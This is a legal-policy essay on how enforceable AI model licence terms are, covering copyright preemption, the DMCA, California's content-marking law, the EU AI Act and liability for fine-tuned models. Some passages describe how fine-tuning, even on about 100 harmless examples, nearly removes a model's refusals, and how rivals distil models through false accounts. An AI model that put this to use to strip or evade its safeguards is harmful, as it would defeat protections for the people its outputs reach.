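A third party may download a firm's fine-tuned version of a model without ever clicking to accept the original provider's terms. If the firm mistakenly labelled that version Apache 2.0, the third party never agreed to the provider's use restrictions. The provider could still sue for infringement if it holds a valid copyright in the model, because it never permitted this use. Otherwise the third party needs no permission, and the provider probably has no claim against it. A flow-down clause, which requires the firm to pass the restrictions on to later users, therefore depends heavily on a copyright that Henderson and Lemley doubt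 exists.

The provider can sue the firm for failing to pass the terms on, but the firm may be too small to pay damages, and the third party can keep using the model.

If the firm did pass the terms on, the third party's contract is with the firm. The provider can enforce that contract only if the law treats the provider as an intended beneficiary, so a licence could require the firm to name the provider as entitled to enforce the restrictions. In *Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio*, a non-profit that had bought Vizio televisions claimed to be an intended beneficiary of the GPL and sued for the source code of the GPL software in them. It did not rely on any copyright of its own. In 2022 a federal judge sent the case to a California state court, reasoning that a promise to supply source code goes beyond anything in copyright law.

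Outputs spread even more easily than weights. If a customer posts a chatbot's answers online and a competitor trains a model on them, the competitor has made no agreement with the provider. Many providers also disclaim ownership of the answers or assign it to the customer. Henderson and Lemley point out that this makes it harder for providers to show that someone's later use of the text has injured them.

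### When federal copyright law overrides a contract

The firm could also raise preemption as a defence. Under section 301 of the US Copyright Act, federal law displaces a state-law right in a work if copyright covers that kind of work and the right is equivalent to one a copyright owner has. Contract law is state law, so the firm could argue that the provider is using a contract to create a copyright that Congress did not grant.

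Most courts have held that copyright law can preempt state-law claims even over material that copyright doesn't protect. Congress left facts and unoriginal collections free for anyone to copy, and that choice would mean little if each state could reverse it. One appeals court decision, *Dunlap* (2004), held otherwise on a claim over ideas, and Henderson and Lemley hope other courts will ignore it.

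A claim normally survives copyright preemption if it has an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. US appeals courts disagree about whether a party's agreement to a contract is enough to provide that element.

In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company had compiled telephone listings from more than 3,000 directories and sold them on CD-ROM. The consumer version came with a licence that forbade commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and sold access to the listings online for less than the company charged. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, assumed that copyright didn't protect the listings but enforced the licence anyway. It reasoned that a contract is not equivalent to a copyright, because a contract binds only the people who make it, while a copyright binds everyone. The situation is quite similar to that of an open-weight licence, since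 the company had spent a lot assembling data it might not own and had sold it on terms that limited its use.

*ML Genius v. Google* (2022) had the opposite outcome. Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, and its terms forbade visitors to copy the transcriptions for commercial purposes. Genius accused Google of showing them in search results and sued for breach of contract, because it did not own the copyright in the songs. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that federal law preempted the claim because Genius was trying to control copying. The decision is an unpublished order that does not bind later panels, but the court had used similar reasoning in a published 2019 case. The Supreme Court declined to hear Genius's appeal.

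A provider that sued in Chicago would therefore probably get past this defence, while one that sued in New York might not. The outcome in California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, is harder to predict. In 2017 the legal scholar Guy Rub counted the Ninth Circuit among the courts that follow *ProCD*, but Henderson and Lemley list it as a court that may have moved away from that decision.

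Federal law can also preempt a contract claim if enforcing the contract would obstruct the purposes of that law, even if the contract has an extra element. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (May 2024), William Alsup, a federal judge in California, dismissed claims on this ground against a company that copied and sold public posts from X. Alsup thought X's terms would let it exclude people from material that belonged to its users, deprive them of fair use (the right to copy for certain purposes without permission), and restrict the use of facts that Congress had left free. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024) warns of significant consequences for companies that rely on terms of use to prevent scraping, the automated copying of data from websites. Davis Polk's *Recent District Court decision casts doubt on terms of use barring data* reads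 the ruling more broadly, as a threat to any contract term that limits the use of data a company does not own.

That would include a licence for uncopyrightable weights. However, other judges don't have to follow Alsup, and he distinguished X's standard terms, which bound hundreds of millions of users, from a contract that two sophisticated parties had negotiated. If the provider is worried about his reasoning, it has good reason to negotiate individually with a hospital group instead of relying on its standard licence.

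### Rulings from 2025 and 2026

Several newer disputes test the same ideas. They all concern copying content from websites, often to train AI, so they apply to model licences only by analogy.

The case most helpful to providers is one in which Anthropic, itself a provider, is the defendant. Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court over the copying of its users' posts to train Claude, bringing a breach of contract claim and four other state-law claims. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent it back. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Thompson accepted that copyright law covers content like Reddit's, but found that each claim concerned something more than copying, including "contractual restrictions on the method and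 purpose of access".

A model provider could use that phrase, since a ban on medical advice restricts the purpose for which people may use a model. Rijo notes that the order decided only which court would hear the case, not the merits, and that the court had to resolve any doubt in favour of the state court. In parts of the order, the court wrote that Reddit had proved its allegations, but Anthropic had not yet had to answer them.

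Anthropic raised preemption again in the state court, and the two companies argued about it for nearly two hours on 12 August (Daily Journal, *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing*, 2026). *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (Miller, 2026) reports that the judge seemed receptive to Reddit's argument about its users' privacy but did not indicate how he would rule. A decision based on that argument would be less useful to a model provider, whose licence usually protects no privacy interest.

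Other rulings have favoured preemption. In *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI* (December 2025), a case brought by a publisher, the court held that federal law generally preempts state-law claims over the use of copyrighted material. Barry Sookman (2025) explains that the court followed two California decisions from 2024, one of which had dismissed claims that AI companies unjustly enriched themselves by using programmers' code. In New York, Reddit is suing the AI search company Perplexity and SerpApi, which collects search results. According to Mealey's *Judge* (2026), the court dismissed Reddit's unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims as preempted.

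Reddit won on unjust enrichment in California and lost on it in New York within about four months. That kind of claim is probably unreliable for a provider, because it doesn't depend on anything the defendant agreed to. A breach of contract claim at least gives a court that follows *ProCD* a reason to find an extra element, and the New York decision did not reject a contract claim.

### Claims that do not depend on a contract

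The provider might try to avoid these problems by suing instead under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids people to get around technical measures that protect copyrighted works. If the firm's fine-tuning removed the model's refusals, the provider could argue that the firm had got around such a measure.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Henderson and Lemley think a claim that fine-tuning away a model's refusals breaks this ban would fail. Refusals control what a model writes, not who can copy its weights, and a customer can weaken them by accident. The Copyright Office took a similar view in 2024, when it declined to create an exemption for AI safety researchers because it thought that bypassing a model's safeguards, including by fine-tuning, did not break section 1201.

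Newer cases show how important it is to own a copyright or act for someone who does. Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed Google's DMCA complaint against SerpApi because Google had not plausibly alleged that the owners of the content in its search results had authorised its protections. YouTube creators fared better against ByteDance, as Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* describes, and Reddit's DMCA claims in New York also went ahead. A provider with no copyright in its weights or their outputs would be in a weaker position than Google, because there might be no copyright owner to authorise the protection.

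The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is a federal law against hacking. Companies used to invoke it against people who broke a website's terms, until the Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). People now exceed their authorised access only by entering a part of a computer that is off limits to them, not by misusing what they may lawfully see. The health-software firm trains a model file it already has on its own machine, so it does not enter any computer that is off limits to it.

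The Act could still matter to a hosted service. If a banned customer returns through false accounts, the provider can base a claim on the access itself. Henderson and Lemley expect claims over evading a login to do better than claims over terms of use. Some of the conduct in the distillation dispute may have involved this kind of access.

Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A thief who copied a closed model's weights could therefore face a strong claim, but the law does not protect weights that anyone can download. A provider that releases weights only to approved applicants who promise confidentiality may keep the protection until somebody leaks the weights widely.

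Distillation is harder to classify. Federal law allows people to discover a secret by reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it operates, and training on a model's answers might count as that. But the same law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, so a company that lied about its identity would have a weaker defence than an ordinary customer. The provider would also have to explain which secret its answers revealed, since it sells them to the public.

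### Bans on competition and terms about safety

Henderson and Lemley expect bans on training competing models to be the least likely to be enforced. These terms control copying and derivative works, as the terms in *ML Genius* did, and they also restrain trade. The companies that impose them often argue in court that fair use allows them to train on other people's work. A judge may not be sympathetic when the same companies forbid others to train on theirs.

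If a provider sued for copyright infringement, the defendant could plead copyright misuse, a defence against owners who use a copyright to control more than it covers. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a software licence forbade customers to develop competing software for 99 years, and the court refused to enforce the copyright. This defence works only against a copyright claim, so a provider that sued for breach of contract would avoid it. Antitrust law could still apply. Companies may usually refuse to deal with a competitor, but courts are more suspicious when a company offers access on condition that the customer does not compete.

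Henderson and Lemley also say that California voids agreements not to compete, but this statement is somewhat too broad. The state's supreme court decided in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) that courts should judge such restraints between businesses by their overall effect on competition. A large AI company might therefore be able to defend a narrow ban on copying its model, but it would find a ban on all competing products much harder to justify.

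Courts are more likely to enforce safety terms because their purpose has less to do with copying. If a group uses a chatbot to write disinformation, the provider's complaint is about deception. Henderson and Lemley compare this to *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001), in which a clothing company put a photograph of surfers in its catalogue, named them and sold shirts like theirs. The surfers' claim survived preemption because it concerned the use of their identities, not just the reproduction of a picture. Alsup likewise said in *X Corp.* that copyright law should not displace state privacy laws. Judges may also be more willing to enforce a term that prevents harm to outsiders.

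This favours specific terms. A ban on impersonating real people protects an interest that has little to do with copyright, while a ban on infringing other people's copyrights is much closer to a copyright claim. Midjourney once backed a ban of the second kind with a threat to "come find You and collect that money". Under Alsup's approach, even a good safety term might be unenforceable, because the provider would still be controlling how others use something it does not own.

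The best wording for a safety requirement depends on whether copyright protects the model's weights, a point Henderson and Lemley do not discuss. If it does, the provider should say that a firm may release its fine-tuned version only if that version passes a safety test, because this wording makes the test a condition of the licence. Without copyright protection, the same wording looks like a private right to control distribution, which federal copyright law may preempt. A plain promise to run the test and publish the result looks more like Vizio's duty to supply source code. A cautious drafter would include both terms and state that each remains in force if the other is unenforceable.

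### What untested terms achieve

A term can influence people before any court has ruled on it. Henderson and Lemley accept that companies may comply to avoid an expensive case, even one they would probably win. They also cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel bound by contracts the law would not enforce.

The health-software firm has a further reason to be careful, because hospitals and investors may ask about its licences. They would not be reassured to hear that the licence forbids medical use but probably isn't enforceable in New York. Uncertainty about whether the firm has the right to use the model would harm its business nearly as much as clearly lacking that right.

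The effect is much weaker on an anonymous developer with no customers or lawyers, who may be more likely to do harm. The terms can also deter useful research without stopping criminals. The Llama 3.2 policy forbids users to circumvent safety measures and makes no exception for research, so a university may drop a study of how easily fine-tuning removes those measures.

Providers have mixed interests in settling whether such terms are enforceable. A court that enforced Reddit's terms would make Anthropic's own ban on training competing models look stronger. Yet Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* quotes a filing in which Anthropic dismissed Reddit's contract and tort claims as "mere labels". If Anthropic won that case, a company accused of distilling Claude could cite the ruling against it. Strong website terms may do more harm than good to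 a company that trains on the public web.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

Providers face similar trouble over copyright in Europe, though their contracts may be easier to enforce there. EU copyright protects a work only if it is its author's own intellectual creation, and model weights may not qualify because training software sets them. British law has an unusual rule that gives copyright in computer-generated works with no human author to whoever made the arrangements necessary to create them. That description fits an AI developer quite well, but the provider would still have to show that weights are an original work of a kind the statute covers. The British government has also consulted on abolishing the rule.

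Both systems also have a database right, which the United States lacks. It protects a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database, even if the work involved no creativity. A training dataset might well qualify, but the weights probably don't, because a database must consist of independent items that people can access individually, and a single weight means nothing by itself. The EU right belongs only to makers based in Europe, so an American company could not normally claim it.

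The lack of a database right can help a provider. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the airline's website terms forbade people to extract flight data for commercial purposes, but a price-comparison company did so anyway. The EU's highest court assumed that neither copyright nor the database right protected the data. It held that the EU's database rules, which guarantee lawful users certain freedoms, therefore did not limit what Ryanair could impose by contract, though national law might. This is almost the reverse of *ML Genius*, where Genius had no claim because it held no copyright of its own. A provider that sued the health-software firm in Europe could rely on its licence without facing an equivalent of section 301.

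Enforcing the terms against the third party remains difficult, because European contracts also generally bind only those who agree to them. However, English law lets someone outside a contract enforce it if the contract says so. If the firm's own licence to the third party had given the provider that right, the provider could sue the third party directly.

Unfair-terms law is a bigger obstacle in Europe, mainly in contracts with consumers. Under EU and UK rules, a standard term does not bind consumers if it creates a significant imbalance against them, contrary to good faith. *Private ordering, generative AI and the ‘platformisation paradigm’* (Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues, 2025) compared the terms of 13 generative AI services in early 2023. Every provider left users with the risk of an output infringing copyright, and some, including OpenAI, also required users to cover the provider's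 losses. Edwards and colleagues think such clauses may be wholly or partly invalid in consumer contracts in many countries, though a user would need the money to challenge them.

A ban on fraud would easily pass that test, but a clause that made patients pay the provider's legal costs because the firm's chatbot had misbehaved probably would not. The firm gets less protection because it is a business, but German courts also review standard terms between companies, so the firm might challenge the automatic termination in NVIDIA's guardrail clause there.

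## Laws that require such terms or give them effect

A legislature can give legal force to a licence term that courts might not otherwise enforce. California did this in 2024 by requiring providers to include a specific term in their licences. It replaced that requirement in September 2026, less than two months after the requirement took effect. Under the EU's AI Act, the wording of a licence can change who owes which duties, though the EU has not required providers to use any particular term.

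### California's marking rule

The California AI Transparency Act requires AI companies to hide a mark in the images, video and audio their systems generate. Software can read the mark to identify the company, the system and the date. The rule does not apply to text, so the health-software firm does not have to mark its written replies, though it would have to mark any replies spoken in a synthetic voice.

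A company could obey this rule and then license its system to somebody who switched the marking off. To prevent that, the original text of the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) obliged providers to "require by contract" that licensees keep the system's ability to mark content. If a provider knew that a licensee had removed this ability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. Providers could not drop this safety condition, whereas NVIDIA could drop its guardrail clause.

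These duties were due to start on 1 January 2026, but the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed them until 2 August. At first they applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). On 30 September California enacted a further amendment, SB 1000. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), it took effect immediately and replaced the revocation rule.

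Under the current text (CalMatters, 2026), a provider must tell licensees about their legal duties when it grants the licence, but need not write those duties into the contract. If the provider later learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to terminate the licensee's permission or send a notice. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, including any copies and modified versions, and to report to the provider which it did. If the provider gets no report, or the licensee admits doing neither, the provider must tell the state's Attorney General.

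Suppose the health firm fine-tunes a licensed speech model and removes the mark because it adds noise. If the provider finds out at noon on a Monday, it has until noon on Thursday to act, and the firm then has until noon the following Monday. Under the old rule, the licence would have ended by noon on Friday. The new rule can take three days longer, but it lets a firm that made an honest mistake keep its product.

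The legal duty to repair or stop applies to a licensee "that receives a notice", and SB 1000 removed the sentence that required licensees to stop after revocation. A provider that only terminates the licence therefore has to rely on the licence itself, despite the doubts about copyright and preemption. If the provider sends a notice, the licensee has a statutory duty to act even if no court would enforce the licence, so a cautious provider would both send a notice and terminate the licence.

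The rule still depends on what the provider knows. SB 1000 expressly relieves providers of any duty to monitor their licensees. That protects customers' privacy, but a provider that doesn't monitor them may never learn anything that would require it to act. Providers also cannot notify people who downloaded the weights anonymously.

Other parts of the law partly fill this gap. SB 1000 removed the million-user threshold, so anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California now has to mark its images, video and audio. This rule probably covers a third party who publishes a fine-tuned image model, whatever the model's licence. Morgan Lewis notes that, from 1 January 2027, sites that host models may not knowingly offer systems that do not comply with it.

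The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately for a provider. A year of violations would cost a provider about $1.8 million, which a large AI company could easily afford but a hobbyist could not. Only the Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue, and there is no sign that any has done so. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a lawsuit against OpenAI on 15 November, but that suit concerns cybersecurity incidents and an alleged lack of safeguards for models in development. Courts are unlikely to interpret the original revocation rule, because SB 1000 ended any earlier lawsuit over conduct that the new text allows.

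### The open-source dispute over revocation

Earlier drafts of SB 1000 would have kept the compulsory licence terms and cut the termination deadline to 72 hours. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) listed no opposition on 16 June. Later that month, GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs in asking for changes. They argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable, so a developer who used one could not obey an order to revoke it. They asked instead for a duty to notify downstream users, which they said was enough under an EU code of practice.

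The Software Freedom Conservancy, the non-profit that sued Vizio, disagreed. In a post on its blog, *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, Kühn (2026) argued that no widely used generative AI system is open source anyway. Kühn added that people who redistribute software under permissive licences such as MIT can impose extra terms, and that the GPL already ends the rights of anyone who violates it.

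These replies are only partly convincing. Kühn was mainly thinking of products that run on a company's servers, whereas the coalition's members host or release downloadable models. A provider can add a termination clause to its next release, but the clause will not apply to copies already released under an irrevocable licence. The GPL ends a user's rights only if the user breaches the GPL, and removing a mark does not breach it. Kühn also points to a GPL clause for developers whose other legal obligations conflict with the licence, but that clause requires them to stop distributing the software altogether, which few open-source developers would want to do.

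WITNESS (2026), a group that helps people record and preserve video evidence, supported compulsory termination. It wrote in August that once a licensee removes the marks, only termination can stop the licensee from carrying on indefinitely. This was true of the draft, but the final law also requires the licensee to repair the system or stop. The coalition got most of what it wanted, since a provider can now send a notice without terminating the licence.

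### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply to systems for certain high-risk purposes, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, document it and have it assessed before sale. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of somebody else's system so that it becomes high-risk takes over as provider of the changed system.

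The original provider must then normally cooperate by supplying information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The change of purpose moves the main duties to the firm whether or not such a term exists. If one does, the firm could have to document a system whose maker will not explain how it works.

A provider has an obvious reason to exclude high-risk uses even if it does not expect customers to obey. It is less clear how prominent the exclusion must be. A ban on medical uses deep in an acceptable use policy might not be clear enough, especially if the provider's advertisements showed its system in a hospital, because a system's intended purpose under the Act also depends on sales material.

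Article 25 covers finished systems, not models alone. If the health firm downloads weights and builds its own triage product, it is the provider from the start. The article matters more if the firm buys a finished chatbot and adapts it for triage.

The firm has some time to prepare for the high-risk duties. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

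A licence that excludes the EU can also change who has those model duties. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the original developer remains responsible for the model unless it explicitly excludes distribution in the EU. If the health firm ignored such an exclusion and sold its product to European clinics, it could both breach the licence and take on the model provider's duties. Meta's exclusion for Llama 4 may be too narrow to have this effect, since it lets people in Europe use finished products that contain the model.

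### When fine-tuning makes someone a model provider

Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A company that fine-tunes such a model can become a provider too if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

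Suppose the provider trained a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. At about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, the training took

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Fully fine-tuning the model on a million tokens of patient messages takes only about 4.8 × 10¹⁶ operations, so the health firm is below the threshold by a factor of five million. To reach it, the firm would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, or 25 billion messages of 200 tokens each.

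If the firm does not know how much computing power the provider used and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set a substitute threshold. According to Freshfields, this is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. In this example the lower figure works out at about 700 billion tokens. That is about a seventh of the threshold that applies when the computing power is known, but the firm's fine-tuning would still fall far below it.

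Some companies do exceed the EU threshold. Cursor's Lee Robinson, playing down the role of Kimi K2.5 in Composer 2, said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing power. On that estimate, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing power as the original model's, or about nine times the threshold, and Cursor would probably count as a model provider in Europe.

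According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, people who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Their duties are then supposed to cover only the modification, so Cursor, if it became a provider, would have to document its own training but not Moonshot's.

The threshold may be a reasonable way to find companies that have built something close to a new model, but it is a poor way to find models that have lost their safeguards. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless examples, which takes negligible computing power, and nearly eliminated its refusals on a standard test. For nearly all fine-tuning, therefore, the only rules about keeping a general-purpose model's refusals are still those in its licence.

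### Use restrictions and the open-source exemption

The AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from having to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or a separate information pack for companies that build on the model. They still need the copyright policy and the summary of training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, and must choose a free and open-source licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. A research-only licence does not meet this licensing condition. Meta's limit of 700 million users and the Muse licence's requirement that larger businesses get separate permission are also hard to reconcile with it.

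It is less clear whether a licence with a short list of banned uses, such as OpenRAIL-M, qualifies for the exemption, because it lets everyone modify and share the model but not use it for every purpose. A provider that wanted to be sure of the exemption would choose Apache 2.0 or MIT.

The exemption therefore gives providers a small reason to drop their use restrictions. It is probably not decisive for a company like Meta, which can afford to write documentation. A university group with no lawyers might well choose the licence with less paperwork. Its model would then reach the health firm without a ban on fraud or a duty to pass anything on.

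### Three ways to regulate modified models

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares the options for governments that already regulate the companies behind large models. A government could regulate downstream developers directly, require those companies to control what people do to their models, or pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, the law of compensation for harm.

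Regulating downstream developers directly would let an authority act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the provider. Developers might have to register, test their modified models, replace lost safeguards or report incidents. Responsible firms would also know what the law required of them. The large number of developers would make such regulation difficult. Williams and colleagues note that the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service alone grew from about 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Many small firms could not afford to comply or would ignore the rules, and a firm that uses a closed model may know too little about it to assess the risks.

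If governments regulated the original providers instead, they would have far fewer companies to supervise. Providers might have to vet customers, test how their models behave after modification, or do extra checks before allowing fine-tuning that uses more than 10% of the original computing power. Williams and colleagues also suggest requiring providers to work out which modifications are likely to raise risks to an unacceptable level, prohibit them in their licences, and enforce the prohibition. The EU already has comparable requirements for the terms of service of social media platforms.

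They give fine-tuning that would degrade safeguards as an example of a modification to prohibit. Taken literally, this would ban a lot of ordinary work. Cao and colleagues found that training on everyday datasets often degrades safeguards. A workable version would instead limit the measured loss of safeguards in released models.

Requiring a provider to enforce a term also does not make the term enforceable. The provider could sue the health firm and lose because the provider has no copyright in the weights. A statute could avoid this by applying the prohibition directly to the firm, as California now does for marking. The provider would then only have to tell the firm about the prohibition and report violations.

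Williams and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks to putting these duties on providers. A provider that risks a penalty for its customers' modifications may forbid fine-tuning, which would stop useful work along with harmful work and give large AI companies more power over others. It may also monitor its customers much more closely and keep their conversations for long periods to prove it did so. For the health firm, this could mean that more strangers read its patients' messages.

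Many of the duties would also be impractical for open models. Even with closed models, if the law restricts only the main company, that company could set up a subsidiary to do the forbidden fine-tuning. A law could close this loophole by holding the parent company responsible.

Guidance and tort law would be the least burdensome, but Williams and colleagues doubt that either would persuade enough developers to take precautions. They recommend issuing guidance at once and including duties on providers in any law on large models. Direct rules for downstream developers should, in their view, come later, if modified models turn out to cause enough harm. They found surprisingly few verifiable examples of such harm in 2025, partly because an injury is hard to trace to a modification.

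Their sketch of the later rules covers only models that the law already regulates. A developer would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable if it had intentionally or knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards, or had another reason to believe that the modification was dangerous. Relying on knowledge is awkward, because a firm that tested its model and found a problem would come under the rules, while a firm that never tested could truthfully say it did not know that the refusals had weakened. Regulators could reduce this incentive not to test by treating the published research as a reason for every developer to check.

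### Who pays when a fine-tuned model causes harm

Suppose the health firm's model generates advice to double a dose, and a patient follows it and is injured. The provider, the firm and the clinic can agree by contract how to share the cost, but the patient did not sign those contracts and can sue any company that the law makes responsible.

A warranty is a promise about the quality of a product. Open-weight licences usually disclaim all warranties and supply the model "as is", so the firm cannot easily complain to the provider if the model gives bad advice. But the clinic that buys the firm's product may insist on a warranty that the firm has tested it. If the product then fails, the firm owes the clinic compensation and has nobody to recover it from.

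An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Williams and colleagues note that terms of service can include one in favour of either side. Providers more often ask for one than give one, at least for harm that follows from a customer's changes. Suppose a court finds the provider and the firm each liable for the patient's entire $1 million loss, and the firm has promised to indemnify the provider but can pay only $200,000. The patient can collect the full amount from the provider. The provider then claims $1 million from the firm, gets $200,000 and bears the other $800,000.

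An indemnity from a small company is therefore worth little unless the company is insured, and a provider that relies on one should require proof of insurance. If the court holds only the firm liable, the patient goes without the $800,000.

Whether the provider is liable depends on the country and the facts. Ordinary negligence law requires everyone to take reasonable care to avoid harming others. The provider could argue that the firm's training caused the bad advice and that its licence prohibited medical use. The prohibition might help show that the provider did not intend or encourage this use, but the patient never agreed to the licence. The patient could reply that the danger was foreseeable, since providers have known since 2023 that even harmless fine-tuning weakens safeguards. The firm may be easier to hold liable, because a company that trains a model for patients can more readily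 foresee how it might hurt them.

A patient would find any of this hard to prove without access to the training data or the test results. A safety condition in the licence could help by requiring the firm to test its model and publish the results. The patient's lawyer could then read them, and a missing test would look bad for the firm in court. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest that official guidance could influence what judges regard as reasonable care.

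The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 will make it easier for injured people to claim compensation. It treats software as a product and covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as its manufacturer, and this could well apply to the health firm. No contract can exclude or limit the companies' liability to the injured person. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity, so a hobbyist who shares an adapter is less likely to be liable than a firm that sells access to one.

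Williams and colleagues mention a licence term that would make the downstream developer pay any fine a regulator imposed on the provider. Courts in some countries may refuse to enforce such a term, because a fine does much less to punish or deter the provider if someone else pays it. The term would also frighten a small firm, because a fine set for a large AI company could exceed everything the firm owns.

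### Banning harmful uses directly

Henderson and Lemley object to governing AI through licences at all. They think legislatures should decide which uses of AI are bad and restrict those by statute, instead of leaving that choice to the companies that make the models.

They see the California Act of 2024 as a sign that policymakers put too much faith in private terms, and they give other examples from the same year. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked about the risks of open models in fields such as health care and criminal justice, Meta pointed to the prohibited uses in its Llama 2 policy. The agency later raised the possibility of having officials approve model licences before a company releases the weights, but courts might not enforce even a well-written licence that officials had approved.

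A statute has advantages over a licence. It applies to the third party who downloaded the health firm's model without agreeing to anything, and the state can enforce it even if the provider would rather keep a valuable customer. Elected legislators have a better claim than a company's lawyers to decide what people may not do with a widely used technology. A statute can also cover the fine-tuned model itself. Williams and colleagues cite a British bill from 2025 that would make it a crime to optimise an AI model to produce child sexual abuse material. Under such a law, prosecutors would not need to establish whose licence the developer had broken or whether anyone owned the weights.

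Statutes also have limits, as Henderson and Lemley partly concede. If courts refuse to enforce private terms, providers lose one of their few tools against misuse, and legislatures may take years to replace it. Fraud, harassment and hacking are already crimes, yet people use AI for all of them. An anonymous developer abroad is about as hard to prosecute as to sue. A provider that hosts its model can suspend an account the same day under its own terms, and it would be odd to require a conviction first.

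A ban on harmful uses would also fail to cover the health firm, which uses its model for a lawful purpose and weakens the model's refusals by accident. To cover that case, a legislature would have to require a precaution, such as a test before release, as well as ban harmful uses. It would then face the same choices as the drafter of a safety condition.
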